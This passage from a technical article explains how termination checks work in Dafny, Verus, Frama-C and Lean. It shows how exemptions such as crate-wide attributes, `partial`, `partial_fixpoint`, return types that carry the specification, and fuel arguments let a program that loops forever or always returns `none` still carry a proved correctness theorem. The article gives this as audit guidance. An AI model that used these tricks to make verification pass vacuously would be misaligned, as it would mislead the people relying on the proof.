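The command returns exit code 0, the usual signal for success, even when it reports findings, so an automated pipeline that checks only the exit code would accept the looping sort. The option `--compare-report` fixes this by comparing the new report with a stored one and failing if they differ. A team can store a report that it has checked, and any new exemption will then stop the build.

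Searching the source text for the string `decreases *` is less reliable than running the audit command. Dafny ignores white space and comments between symbols, so `decreases*` and `decreases /* comment */ *` have the same meaning but don't match the search. The audit command parses the program first, so these variations should not affect it.

### What Verus requires of each kind of function

Verus has three kinds of function. According to a table in *Verus* (2023), a paper on the tool's design, functions in the "spec" and "proof" modes must terminate, while the entry for executable functions is "nontermination ok".

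Verus is as strict as Dafny about ghost code. According to Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel*, the programmer must write a decreases clause for every recursive spec function. As in Dafny, the clause can list several values. Verus' *Lexicographic decreases clauses* uses the Ackermann function as an example. Its second argument, n, can grow enormously between calls, but the measure (m, n) still decreases because m is compared first and decreases whenever n grows.

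A programmer can also restrict where a definition applies. Verus' *decreases … when … via …* describes a "when" condition that Verus may assume while proving that the measure decreases. For example, a function that adds up the numbers from n down to 0, defined over all integers, would recurse forever from −1, so n isn't a valid measure without a restriction. With the condition n ≥ 0, the proof succeeds. For negative n, the function has some unknown value, like x / 0 in ghost code, and no contradiction arises because the recursive equation no longer applies.

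Sometimes the measure does fall but Verus can't prove it without help. The same page defines a function that counts how many times a number must be halved, by shifting its binary digits, to reach 1. For 8 the count is 3, because the number goes to 4, 2 and then 1. Verus does not prove on its own that the shifted number is smaller, so the programmer adds one line that sends this fact to a special solver for binary arithmetic.

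### Verus' check on executable code

According to Verus' *Lightweight termination checking*, Verus allows executable code to diverge, but by default it requires a decreases clause on every executable loop and every recursive executable function. The developers advise treating the check as a lint, a test for likely mistakes rather than a guarantee. It proves that a function terminates assuming that every function it calls does too, and Verus doesn't check that assumption at the call.

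An attribute called `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` turns the check off. With it, the Verus version of the looping sort and its caller is:

```
spec fn sorted(s: Seq<i32>) -> bool {
    forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i < j < s.len() ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn sort(v: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: Vec<i32>)
    ensures
        sorted(r@),
        r@.to_multiset() == v@.to_multiset(),
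{
    loop { }
}

fn client(v: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: Vec<i32>)
    ensures
        sorted(r@),
{
    sort(v)
}
```

Under the documented rules, both functions pass the termination check. The attribute exempts `sort`, and `client` needs no termination proof because it has no loop or recursion. The header of `client` would be the same if `sort` were a real insertion sort. In Dafny, the method corresponding to `client` fails until the programmer marks it `decreases *`.

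The difference comes from what each tool puts in a function's contract, since a verifier checks a caller using only the contract of the function it calls. Dafny's contracts use the `decreases *` mark to show that a function may not return, while Verus's contracts don't include this information.

Dafny requires every method that calls a possibly endless search, directly or indirectly, to carry a clause that its author may not care about. Verus lets a programmer write such a search in a library without burdening its users, but a reader has to inspect the whole chain of calls to learn whether a client function returns.

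The exemption can also be far from the function it affects. Verus' *Attributes* explains that it can apply to a function, a module or a crate (a whole Rust package), and that it covers everything inside. One line at the top of a crate can therefore disable the check for hundreds of functions without any sign of it in their own code.

The same page lists a second attribute, `assume_termination`, which makes Verus assume that an executable function terminates without a decreases clause. The developers describe it as currently unneeded because Verus does not check whether callees terminate. It would matter only if Verus began to impose a requirement on callers, as Dafny does. A third attribute, `external_body`, makes Verus ignore a function's body and assume its contract holds. Verus does not detect an infinite loop in such a body, but reviewers already have to examine these functions by hand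 because they could also return a wrong answer.

### From a lint to a guarantee

Checking each function separately can prove that a whole program terminates. If every function passes without an exemption, then the functions that call nothing terminate, so the functions that call only those terminate, and so on up the call graph. The argument fails for any function that calls, directly or indirectly, code that Verus hasn't verified.

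*Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) uses Verus to prove that each of the project's own functions always returns a result. This requires more than termination, because a Rust function can also panic, meaning that it aborts instead of returning. Verus has a keyword, `no_unwind`, for functions that never panic, but its description of Rust's standard library did not include this guarantee for any of the functions the project used, so the project modified the description. The proof assumes that standard library functions terminate and that the system calls for memory and random numbers do not panic.

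These assumptions are reasonable for functions that copy or compare data. They would be less reasonable for a call that waits, for example for a lock that another thread never releases.

### When Verus changed its default

Verus did not always require decreases clauses on executable code. The 2023 paper's "nontermination ok" described the default behavior, and loops without a clause still verified in late 2024. The requirement came later. The current Verus guide describes it but does not give a date.

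An older Verus result for a program with loops or recursion thus supports only partial correctness, so "verified" was a weaker guarantee than it is now. This is no reason to think that most of these programs hang, since people normally write loops to finish.

The size of the difference depends on the kind of program. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling* (2026) counted how often programs in several collections use each Verus feature. Loop invariants, a sign that a program has a loop, appeared in 45.9% of the programs in SAFE and 78.5% of those in AlphaVerus, both collections of small verified programs. They appeared in fewer than 10% of the programs in a benchmark extracted from real Rust systems. The old default therefore mattered most for small algorithmic exercises, although a function without a loop can still call one that has a loop.

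It also matters who wrote the executable code. The SAFE collection started from existing Rust programs, and a model added the proofs, so the loops were there before anyone tried to verify them. In the training-data paper's own method, a model writes both the program and the proof, and the pipeline keeps the result if Verus accepts it. Under the old default, that test would not have removed a program whose loop never ends.

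Anyone can update an old result by rerunning the file with a current version. Most loops in small programs count up to a limit, so a clause such as `decreases n - i` is often enough. No such clause works for the looping sort. The crate-wide attribute restores the old behaviour in one line, though, and a maintainer with hundreds of failing loops has an obvious reason to add it. A successful rerun is therefore evidence of termination only if the attribute is absent.

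### Finding the exemptions in a Verus program

The Verus guide's page on attributes mentions the `--no-cheating` mode only as flagging `assume` statements, which make the solver accept a fact without proof. Its entries for `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` and `assume_termination` don't mention the mode. Going by this documentation, a clean run under `--no-cheating` is not evidence that the program terminates. A reviewer should search for the two attributes on functions and at the top of each crate and module, and should read every body marked `external_body`.

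The test from the previous section, replacing a postcondition with "false", also works here, but only on one function at a time. If a reviewer gives client the postcondition "false", verification fails, because sort's contract promises a sorted list, which doesn't imply "false". Sort does verify with "false", and if the reviewer leaves that postcondition in place, client then verifies with "false" too. The reviewer therefore has to start at the bottom of the call graph and work upwards.

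### Two defaults in Frama-C

Jessie, a proof plug-in for the C analysis platform Frama-C, went through a change like Verus' about fifteen years earlier. In May 2010, during a discussion of non-terminating loops on the Frama-C mailing list, a user named Boris Hollas believed that his version already supported the JessieTerminationPolicy setting, because an example that used it had worked. Marche (2010), in *Non-terminating loops*, guessed that his version was ignoring the setting. The example worked anyway because the lenient policy it requested was the default before version 2.23 of the underlying Why tool.

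Marche also explained that the default had changed because a user had asked that proving all of a program's conditions should guarantee total correctness. The developers agreed to make this the default, and from then on Jessie always generated a condition for termination. Even an attentive user can easily misread a successful proof. Hollas thought the tool had applied his setting, when it had only skipped the termination check as it always did.

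The exchange also revealed that Jessie did not support Frama-C's `terminates` clause, an annotation that specifies the conditions under which a function returns. The core of Frama-C did support the clause. According to Marche, a user who looked carefully would see a warning.

Another plug-in, WP, gained termination checking in stages. Jochen (2014), in *suggest to provide a command-line option for checking if every loop*, asked for an option to check whether every loop and every recursion had a measure. The developers gave the request low priority. Until December 2021, WP warned that it was ignoring a function's decreases clause. Blanchard (2021), in *[wp] Support decreases clause*, replaced the warning with a check. In one of the tests, two functions are mutually recursive, and the one with the measure n calls the other on n − 1. The proof fails because the other function has no decreases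 clause, so WP has no measure to compare with n.

The patch also contains WP's rule for calls. If the caller is specified to terminate under some condition, WP must prove that this condition implies the callee's termination condition for the arguments of that call. Hoare's division could then carry the clause `terminates y > 0`. WP would have to prove that y is positive if the caller is specified to always terminate, but not if the caller has no termination guarantee. This is more precise than Dafny's mark, which can't distinguish a division that hangs only when the divisor is zero from an endless loop. If the callee has no `terminates` clause, WP fills in a default and prints a warning.

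A change to Frama-C's library files adds the clause `terminates \false` to the contract of a C library function that never returns. The contract already had the postcondition "false", which implied that the function never returns, but a proof of termination could not use that information until someone also wrote it as a `terminates` clause.

The table compares the defaults and exemptions for executable code.

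| Tool | Default | How to opt out | Does the opt-out show at the caller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, loops and recursion | Requires a measure that falls, and usually guesses one | `decreases *` | Yes, every calling method must carry it |
| Dafny, traits across modules | Forbids a class to extend a trait from another module | `{:termination false}` or `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination` | No |
| Verus, since a change after late 2024 | Requires a decreases clause on loops and recursion, and assumes that callees terminate | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` on a function, module or crate | No |
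| Frama-C with Jessie, from Why 2.23 | Always generates a termination condition | The "user" setting of JessieTerminationPolicy | No, since Jessie did not support `terminates` clauses in 2010 |
| Frama-C with WP, from December 2021 | Fills in a missing `terminates` clause at a call and prints a warning | A `terminates` clause that is false or conditional | Yes, if the caller promises to terminate |

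### A termination proof with a weak postcondition

*Kani* (2026), a paper on a model checker for Rust, gives an example in which a tool proves termination but establishes little about the result. The program computes the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers by replacing the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is zero. The programmer attaches the clause `loop_decreases(b)`, and b falls on every pass because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor. Starting from 12 and 8, b takes the values 8, 4 and 0. Kani completes all 202 checks in 0.54 seconds and proves, among other things, a loop invariant that the set of common divisors stays the same.

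The function's postcondition, however, requires only that the result be positive. A one-line function that always returns 1 would terminate and meet that contract, and the contract gives a caller no way to distinguish the two functions.

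## Partial, partial_fixpoint and unsafe definitions in Lean

A Lean definition does two jobs. The compiler turns it into a program, and the kernel treats it as a mathematical function with a value for every argument. Dafny and Verus keep executable code apart from ghost code, so they can let a program run forever without harming the logic. Lean uses one definition for both jobs, so by default every recursive definition needs a termination proof. Lean therefore rejects the simplest endless sort:

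```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := sort xs
```

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions*, Lean looks for an argument that each recursive call replaces with one of its own parts, such as the tail of a list. It also looks for a measure that decreases with each recursive call, which the programmer can state in a `termination_by` clause. This search fails for some functions that do terminate. For example, a countdown that tests `n == 0` and then calls itself on n − 1 fails the check, but it passes if the test is `n = 0`, because Lean's automation can use the fact that n is not zero only when it comes from the `n = 0` test.

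A programmer who has no termination proof for a function can write `partial`, `partial_fixpoint` or `unsafe`. The three keywords differ mainly in what the programmer can still prove about the function.

### What the kernel keeps of a partial function

With the word `partial` in front, Lean accepts the endless sort:

```
partial def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := sort xs
```

The compiler generates code from the recursive body of a `partial` definition. The kernel checks that the definition's type is well formed and is a function type, that the return type has at least one value, and that the body would have the right type if the logic allowed recursion. It then discards the body and keeps an opaque constant, which is a name with a type but no definition that a proof could use.

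The specification of sorting can be a definition of its own:

```
def IsSortedCopy (xs r : List Nat) : Prop :=
  r.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ r.Perm xs
```

Here `Pairwise` expresses that the output is in ascending order, and `Perm` that it has the same contents as the input. An ordinary correctness theorem would state that `IsSortedCopy xs (sort xs)` holds for every list `xs`. A proof could not use the definition of `sort`, so the same proof would work for any function from lists to lists, including one that always returns `[2, 1]`. Since that function does not sort, the theorem has no proof unless Lean's logic is inconsistent.

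A real insertion sort marked `partial` has the same problem. The keyword therefore does not help with a task that asks for a definition and a separate theorem about its result, the usual layout in a proof assistant.

The Lean Language Reference illustrates this with `nextPrime`, which tests n + 1, n + 2 and so on until it finds a prime. It always stops because there are infinitely many primes, but proving termination in Lean takes some work, so the example uses `partial`. Lean can still prove that two functions that build the message "The next prime is …" in different ways are equal, since that doesn't depend on which number `nextPrime` returns. Lean can't prove that the returned number is prime. The printed code returns 1 when n is 0, because its primality test wrongly accepts 1, and an ordinary proof can neither confirm nor refute that it returns 1.

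The `native_decide` tactic is one way around the opacity, as James Gallicchio mentioned in *Usage of partial functions in total function*, a Lean forum thread begun by Reddy (2024). It runs compiled code and accepts the answer, relying on an extra axiom that the compiler's results are correct. It could show that `nextPrime 0` is 1, but it could not prove a theorem about infinitely many lists, and it would hang on the endless sort.

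### When the return type contains the specification

Lean types can include conditions. The type `{ r // IsSortedCopy xs r }` contains lists r that come bundled with a proof that r is a sorted copy of xs. The compiler removes the proof, so at run time the value is an ordinary list. With this return type, an endless sort becomes "correct":

```
theorem sorted_copy_exists (xs : List Nat) :
    ∃ r, IsSortedCopy xs r := ...

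instance (xs : List Nat) : Nonempty { r // IsSortedCopy xs r } :=
  let ⟨r, h⟩ := sorted_copy_exists xs
  ⟨⟨r, h⟩⟩

partial def sort (xs : List Nat) : { r // IsSortedCopy xs r } :=
  sort xs

theorem sort_ok (xs : List Nat) : IsSortedCopy xs (sort xs).val :=
  (sort xs).property
```

The dots stand for an ordinary proof by induction. The empty list is a sorted copy of itself, and inserting a list's first number at the right place in a sorted copy of the rest gives a sorted copy of the whole list.

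This program meets all four of the kernel's conditions. Its type is well formed and is a function type, and the body `sort xs` has the declared return type. The fourth condition is that every return type has a value, for which the Lean Language Reference requires an `Inhabited` or `Nonempty` instance. `Inhabited` supplies a particular value, while `Nonempty` needs only a proof that one exists, which the instance above provides. `sort_ok` extracts the proof from the bundle.

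In the logic, `sort` is an unspecified function that maps each list to a sorted copy. The compiled program hangs on every list, so the theorem is vacuous as a statement about the program. Lean would also accept a sort that sorts short lists correctly and hangs on longer ones.

How much work this saves depends on the existence proof. It saves little for sorting, because the induction above is almost an insertion sort with its correctness proof, and its witness could have been used as the program. If a library already proves that a sorted copy exists, the existence proof takes one line, but the library probably also contains a sort.

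Yes-or-no questions are far easier to cheat on. Suppose a function must decide whether n is prime, with return type `{ b : Bool // b = true ↔ Prime n }`. A correct answer exists for every n, because n is either prime, in which case b is true, or not prime, in which case b is false. The proof uses nothing about primes, so the same few lines work for any property, including whether a given program halts. A function with this return type can therefore loop forever and still pass, without any work on the problem.

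The rule that the return type must have a value blocks some tricks that work in Dafny and Verus, whose verifiers accept an endless loop even when no result could satisfy the postcondition. Hoare's division has no valid remainder when y = 0, so a return type that includes the postcondition is empty there, and Lean rejects the partial function until its type excludes zero. Lean also has no version of the helper `hang()` with the postcondition "false". `partial def whoops : False := whoops` fails because `False` has no proofs, so a caller can't use a hanging call to make the rest of its code logically unreachable.

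Because the function's type already has a value, assuming that the partial function exists adds no new theorems. The program is partially correct in Hoare's sense. If it returns a result, that result is correct, because the kernel has checked the body on the assumption that recursive calls return correct results.

### Callers carry no mark

Rossel (2021), in *Understanding partial*, asked why Lean accepts these two lines:

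```
partial def part (x : Nat) : Nat := part x
def safe (x : Nat) := part x
```

Running `safe` on any number hangs, but its definition isn't marked `partial`. Reddy found the same thing in a Lean textbook, where `process` calls the partial function `dump` but needs no mark because its own recursion is over a finite list and stops. Henrik Böving explained that callers can go unmarked without making the logic unsound because partial functions are opaque and have inhabited return types. Marking callers would help someone who wants to know whether a program returns, but Lean's `partial` exists to keep the logic sound.

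Loops hide the dependence further. Gallicchio (2022), in *how to tell if defs rely on partial defs*, gave an example called `infLoop`, which amounts to this:

```
def infLoop (_ : Unit) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut count := 0
  while true do
    count := count + 1
  return count
```

Locria Cyber (2022) noticed in *partial & while* that a Lean program printing blank lines forever must be marked `partial` if it calls itself, but not if it uses `while true`. At the time, Lean translated every `while` into a call to the library function `Lean.Loop.forIn`, which was itself partial.

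Gallicchio tried to derive a contradiction from `infLoop` by proving that its result equals its result plus one. The attempt failed because the loop was opaque. It would also fail with a transparent loop, because the loop's equation has the form g(n) = g(n + 1), which increases the argument but not the result.

Mario Carneiro replied that partial definitions are "intentionally not viral". He added that tracing dependencies would not show whether a function terminates, because a function marked `partial` may still terminate on every input, as `nextPrime` does.

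### Partial fixpoints

A function defined with `partial_fixpoint`, which Lean users were discussing by February 2025, still needs no termination proof, but its defining equation can be used in proofs. Lean must ensure that the equation has a solution, because some equations, such as f(x) = f(x) + 1 over the integers, have none. Lean's page on the feature describes two kinds of definition that qualify.

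Lean's `partial_fixpoint` accepts two kinds of recursive function. The first kind returns the result of each recursive call unchanged (tail recursion), and its return type has at least one value. An example is `loop(x) = loop(x + 1)`, whose equation is satisfied by any constant function. The second kind returns its result in a suitable monad, which Lean uses to describe computations with effects such as failure or changing state. The simplest is `Option`, whose values are `none` and `some r`. A function that adds 1 to the result of its recursive call is not tail-recursive, but it can qualify if it returns an `Option`, because the addition leaves `none` unchanged.

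For `Option` functions, Lean sets the value to `none` on every input where the equation describes an endless computation. It also generates a theorem named `partial_correctness`. Protzenko (2025), in *reasoning about the outcome of `partial_fixpoint`*, asked for a way to reason about the runs that finish without proving anything about the others, and other users pointed to this theorem. Son Ho, one of Protzenko's collaborators, tried it on a function that looks for heads on an endless tape of coin flips:

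```
def flipCoin (tape : Nat → Bool) (i : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if tape i then some i
  else flipCoin tape (i + 2)
partial_fixpoint
```

The claim is that if `flipCoin tape 0` returns r, then position r of the tape shows heads. To prove this with `partial_correctness`, one replaces the recursive call with an arbitrary function g, assumes that the claim holds whenever g returns, and shows that it then holds for one step of the body.

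1. If position i shows heads, the body returns i, so r = i and position r shows heads.
2. If it shows tails, the body returns whatever g returns from i + 2, and the assumption covers that.

This is Hoare's loop rule in another form. The theorem holds even if the loop never reaches heads. For example, `flipCoin` starts at 0 and checks every second position, so it runs forever on a tape where only odd positions show heads.

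The endless sort takes the argument to its limit:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : Option (List Nat) := sort xs
partial_fixpoint
```

Let P be any relation between the input and the result. The step to prove is now that if P holds whenever g returns, then P holds whenever g returns. The assumption is the same as the conclusion, so the proof is trivial for every P. Therefore "if `sort xs` returns r, then r is a sorted copy of xs" and "if `sort xs` returns r, then r is in descending order" are both theorems.

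Choosing "false" for P proves that `sort xs` is never `some r`, so it is `none` for every list. This is the Lean counterpart of replacing a suspicious function's postcondition with "false" to audit it.

The specification can rule the endless sort out by demanding a result:

```
-- true of the endless sort
∀ xs r, sort xs = some r → IsSortedCopy xs r

-- false of the endless sort
∀ xs, ∃ r, sort xs = some r ∧ IsSortedCopy xs r
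```

The weaker statement has the existence of a result as a hypothesis, which must be proved in the stronger one. A real insertion sort written with `partial_fixpoint` satisfies both. Proving the stronger statement takes an induction on the list, which is the termination argument that `partial_fixpoint` let the programmer postpone. For `flipCoin`, the stronger statement needs a precondition that some even position shows heads.

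Other result types have the same problem. Ho's project uses a type with three cases, `ok`, `fail` and `div`, where `div` represents divergence, and he proved a partial-correctness theorem for the results other than `div`. A specification over such a type has to exclude `div` explicitly.

### Ordinary theorems about functions that hang

When a partial fixpoint returns a plain number or Boolean, no special value represents divergence. Dorais (2025), in *Using `partial_fixpoint`*, showed how far apart the theorem and the running program can then be. He started with an unbounded search:

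```
def find (start : Nat) (p : Nat → Bool) : Nat :=
  if p start then start else find (start + 1) p
partial_fixpoint

def test (p : Nat → Bool) : Bool := p (find 0 p)
```

Dorais proved that `test p` is true exactly when some number satisfies p. If some number does, unfolding the equation finitely many times reaches one. If none does, `find 0 p` is still a number in the logic, though an unspecified one, and `test p` is false because p is false for every number.

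An unbounded search for an exact square root now gives a fully "verified" program:

```
def isSquare (n : Nat) : Bool := test (fun j => j * j == n)
```

By Dorais' theorem, `isSquare n` is true exactly when n is a perfect square. The program returns true on 16 after trying 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it never returns on 15, even though `isSquare 15` can be proved false in Lean. The theorem is an ordinary statement about a Boolean function and doesn't involve `Option`. So `partial_fixpoint` allows the kind of theorem that the opacity of `partial` prevents.

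Dorais then defined a function `min` that returns the smallest value of any function f from numbers to numbers. It looks for an i such that `test` finds no j with f(j) < f(i). Lean can prove that the smallest value of the constant function 0 is 0, but the program doesn't halt for any f, because once it reaches an i where f is smallest, `test` searches forever for a smaller value.

For such functions, even the stronger theorem about `Option` results does not guarantee that the program returns. A function that calls `isSquare 15`, ignores the answer and returns `some r` with a correct `r` satisfies the theorem, but its program hangs unless the compiler removes the unused call. A caller can also test whether the endless sort returned `none`. The test is true in the logic, but the program never finishes running it. To establish that a program returns, one has to prove the stronger theorem and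 also check that everything the program calls terminates.

Gallicchio commented in the same thread that compiled Lean is meant to be only partially correct with respect to the theory, so what Dorais found follows from the design and is not a kernel bug.

### Unsafe definitions and replaced code

An `unsafe` definition may use unrestricted recursion, convert a value from one type to another without a check, and compare memory addresses. It has fewer restrictions than a `partial` definition; for example, its return type can be empty. Any definition that refers to it must also be `unsafe`, just as Dafny requires callers of a `decreases *` method to be marked `decreases *`. Theorems can't be `unsafe`, so no theorem can mention an endless sort marked `unsafe`, and the sort can't be proved to meet a specification.

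The attribute `implemented_by` tells the compiler to replace one definition with another, possibly unsafe one, while the kernel keeps the original. Library authors use it for speed, for instance to compare two trees by address before comparing them node by node. But a programmer could prove an insertion sort correct and then attach a replacement that never terminates. The theorem would still be true of the insertion sort, but the compiled program would hang. A replacement could also return the wrong list, which would break partial correctness. According to the Lean Language Reference, nobody can prove inside Lean that the two versions agree.

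For a `partial` definition, Lean generates an unsafe recursive definition and an opaque constant, and links the two with `implemented_by`, as Böving told Rossel.

Another keyword, `noncomputable`, allows definitions that the logic accepts but the compiler cannot compile. For example, given a theorem that every list has a sorted copy, a noncomputable `sort` could be defined as some sorted copy of its input. An ordinary correctness theorem would hold for this `sort`, but there would be no program to run. A proof checker would accept it unless it also required the definition to compile.

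### While loops since June 2026

For years, nothing could be proved about a `while` loop in Lean because the library function behind it was partial. In November 2025, Bentkamp asked in *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)* whether anyone was working on this. Sebastian Graf, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, mentioned plans for a loop syntax with a built-in termination proof and thought the second quarter of 2026 was a realistic target.

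Lean gained verifiable loops in June 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026). Existing `while` and `repeat` loops now expand into a function that is no longer partial and has a one-step unfolding lemma. The lemma states that running the loop is the same as running the body once and then either stopping or running the loop again. This lemma was impossible to prove for the old, partial function.

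Most users would not apply that lemma by hand but would use `mvcgen`, a tactic that breaks a goal about an imperative program into smaller conditions, much as Dafny does. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* explains that the user must supply an invariant for each loop. For `while` and `repeat`, the new rules also require a termination measure whose values are natural numbers. A `while` loop verified this way is therefore totally correct, provided that its body returns. `infLoop` can't be verified this way because no measure decreases as it runs.

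The unfolding lemma makes it possible to prove things about a `while` loop without a measure. In Lean's *Init.Internal.Order.While*, it holds for every monad with a `MonadTail` instance, and its proof uses the same kind of least fixed point as `partial_fixpoint`. Dorais' argument should carry over to loops in those monads. One could write the search for a square root as a `while` loop followed by a test of the final value, prove the full specification by unfolding, and still have a program that hangs on 15. So a theorem about a `while` loop is not evidence that the loop terminates unless its proof uses the measure rule.

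Lean's current loop function is `repeatM`, documented in *Init.While*. It requires a nonempty result type, as `partial` does, and `implemented_by` attaches a separate run-time version. Users therefore have to trust Lean's developers that the loop's logical definition matches the code that runs.

Lean is also acquiring contracts that look like Dafny's. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published in September, describes experimental `requires`, `ensures`, `invariant` and `assert` clauses, which a tactic called `vcgen` checks. Its examples are `for` loops over lists, such as one that adds up the elements:

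```
def addAll (numbers : List Nat) : StateM Nat Unit
    requires t => t = 0
    ensures _ t => t = numbers.sum
  := do
  for n in numbers invariant seen _ t => t = seen.sum do
    modify (· + n)
```

The invariant is that the state `t` holds the sum of `seen`, the elements already visited. The loop needs no measure because it runs once per element of a finite list. Lean prints a warning that the syntax is experimental, and its developers scheduled a major release of `vcgen` for version 4.35.0, so these details may soon be out of date.

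### Finding the dependence

`#print axioms`, the usual command for auditing a Lean proof, does not show that a function relies on partial code. It lists the axioms that a definition or theorem depends on, and as Carneiro told Gallicchio, opaque definitions are not axioms. It would list the axiom that `native_decide` relies on. For `find` it can list `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any nonempty type, but so much ordinary Lean mathematics uses that axiom that its presence is not evidence about termination.

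Running `#print` on a partial function shows that it is opaque, but this works only for the function itself, so someone checking `safe` would have to know to look at `part`.

The add-on command `#print opaques` follows dependencies through the parts of a definition that matter for computation and lists the opaque definitions and axioms it finds, including partial functions. Dorais ran it on `find` and found that the function uses `Classical.choice`. The list can also include harmless entries, such as the two definitions about the machine's word size that appear for the standard hash map's insert operation, so a long list doesn't mean that a program hangs.

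Neither command checks termination. Since version 4.31.0, the function behind `while` is not a partial definition, so searching a program's dependencies for partial definitions no longer finds its loops. A reviewer who needs to know whether a Lean program returns should search the source, including imported project files, for `partial`, `partial_fixpoint`, `unsafe`, `implemented_by`, `while` and `repeat`, and find the termination argument for each use. The reviewer should look especially closely at the return types of partial functions, because a specification in the return type allows a one-line proof of a correctness theorem.

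## Fuel, bounded loops and unchecked recursion

A Lean function that avoids `partial`, `while` and the other exemptions can still have a vacuous correctness theorem if it takes a fuel argument, a counter that a recursive function passes to itself and that forces it to stop at zero. In verifiers, "fuel" instead means the number of times the solver may unfold a recursive definition during a proof. Bounded model checkers replace a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, and some proof assistants let the user switch off the termination check. These are easy to confuse because each one limits recursion or lifts a limit on it. Solver fuel never weakens the guarantee, but the other three can.

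### A search that gives up

The standard example of a fuel argument is in an interpreter, which runs forever whenever the program it is running does. A language that accepts only terminating functions therefore rejects the obvious definition. *An Evaluation Function for Imp*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, makes the definition acceptable to Rocq by adding a numeric argument that decreases by one at every recursive call. The interpreter returns `None` if this number reaches zero and `Some` final state otherwise.

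The search for an exact square root, which hangs on 15 when nothing limits it, looks like this in Lean with a fuel argument:

```
def root (fuel n x : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  match fuel with
  | 0 => none
  | k + 1 => if x * x = n then some x else root k n (x + 1)
```

With a fuel of 5, `root 5 16 0` tries 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns `some 4`. With a fuel of 4, it stops after 3 and returns `none`. The natural correctness theorem is:

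```
∀ fuel n r, root fuel n 0 = some r → r * r = n
```

The theorem is true of this search, but it is also true of a function that always returns `none`, because `none = some r` is never true. A sort with a fuel argument can satisfy the same kind of theorem by always returning `none`.

Unlike the looping sort, the always-`none` function returns at once on every input, so termination checks and time limits do not catch it. It even has a proof of total correctness, since it always returns a result that meets the postcondition. The fault is in the specification, which allows `none` on every input.

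One repair is to prove that some amount of fuel is enough:

```
∀ n, (∃ r, r * r = n) →
  ∃ fuel r, root fuel n 0 = some r ∧ r * r = n
```

The function that always returns `none` fails this test at n = 16. The textbook's corresponding theorem is that the interpreter returns a final state for some amount of fuel exactly when the program finishes in that state under the language's ordinary rules.

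The chapter also proves that once the function returns a result, adding fuel never changes it. Without that property, a proof that some amount of fuel is enough for each input can be nearly useless. A fake sort could treat the fuel as a code number for a list, return that list if it is a sorted copy of the input, and return `none` otherwise. Every list has a code number, so every input has some fuel that works, yet the function returns `none` for almost any fuel a caller would choose.

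A caller still has to pick a number. The other repair is to calculate one from the input and prove that it is enough:

```
def exactRoot (n : Nat) : Option Nat := root (n + 1) n 0

∀ n r, r * r = n → exactRoot n = some r
```

A fuel of n + 1 covers every candidate from 0 to n, and the square root of a whole number is never larger than the number itself. The theorem also implies that n is not a perfect square if the function returns `none` with this fuel, as `exactRoot 15` does after trying sixteen numbers. Finding such a bound takes much the same work as finding a termination measure, and it isn't always possible. For the 3n + 1 puzzle, proving that some fuel is enough for every positive number would settle the open problem, but a programmer can still prove that any step count the function returns is correct.

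Fuel is a poor limit on running time. The textbook interpreter passes the same remaining fuel to both halves of a sequence of commands, so fuel limits the depth of nested calls, not the number of steps. If a loop of 100 iterations contains another loop of 100 iterations, the inner body runs 10,000 times, but a little over 200 units of fuel are enough.

### A default value when the fuel runs out

Some functions return an ordinary value instead of `none` when the fuel runs out. The textbook's first interpreter with fuel returns the empty state, in which every variable is 0. It returns that state for `while true do skip` with any amount of fuel, so someone relying on this interpreter could prove that the endless loop finishes with X = 0. The chapter switches to `None` and `Some` because the returned state doesn't show whether the program finished or ran out of fuel.

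Whether it is a problem to return a default value when fuel runs out depends on the specification. Suppose a sort returns the empty list on exhaustion. The theorem "the output is in ascending order" then holds for every amount of fuel, even if the function always returns the empty list. The theorem "the output has the same contents as the input" fails when a nonempty input exhausts the fuel. The full specification of sorting is therefore harder to satisfy trivially with a default value than with `none`, because a theorem with the hypothesis `= some r` excludes exhausted runs. Yes-or-no functions are more prone to trivial theorems. If `isSquare` returns false on exhaustion, the theorem "whenever it returns true, the number is a square" also holds for a function that always returns false.

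This pattern also occurs in automatic translation. Aver, a compiler that can produce Lean and Dafny code for proofs, turns certain recursive functions into a helper with a fuel argument and a wrapper that calculates the starting fuel. The helper needs a default value to return when the fuel runs out. If the calculated fuel were too small for some input, a theorem about the translated function would describe a result that the original program does not return.

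A safer default is a value that proofs can't inspect. A thread on the Rocq forum, *Indeterminate value for partial functions trick*, uses one for subtraction on natural numbers, where 2 − 5 has no answer and the function returns `unknown 2`. The hidden definition of `unknown` returns its argument, so the value is 2, but a proof can't use that fact. A programmer who used `unknown` for exhausted fuel would have to prove that the fuel suffices before proving anything specific about the result.

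### Solver fuel

According to Verus' *reveal, reveal_with_fuel, hide*, Verus gives its solver an axiom for each specification function f, stating that f(x) equals the body of f's definition. The solver can then unfold f(x), meaning replace it with that body. For a recursive function, `reveal_with_fuel(f, n)` sets how many times in a row the solver may do this. Dafny's `{:fuel}` attribute and the `--fuel` option in F*, another language with built-in proofs, serve the same purpose.

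The Verus guide defines `is_even` and `is_odd` in terms of each other, with each call moving one step closer to zero. It sets the fuel to 11 to prove `is_even(10)`, because the solver has to unfold one definition for each number from 10 down to 0. In another version, `is_odd(i)` is defined as "not `is_even(i)`", so the solver has to unfold `is_even` eleven times and `is_odd` ten times, and the guide sets the fuel to 21. With too little fuel, the solver stops before it reaches 0 and fails to prove a true statement. Extra fuel doesn't help prove a false statement such as `is_even(9)`, because each unfolding only adds another true equation.

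The equations are true because Verus checks separately that the functions terminate. Low fuel could not replace that check, because a single unfolding of bogus(i) = bogus(i) + 1 is enough for a contradiction. Verus therefore rejects that definition whatever the fuel. The guide's Ackermann example needs both `decreases m, n`, for Verus to accept the definition, and `reveal_with_fuel(ackermann, 9)`, for the solver to calculate that ackermann(2, 3) is 9.

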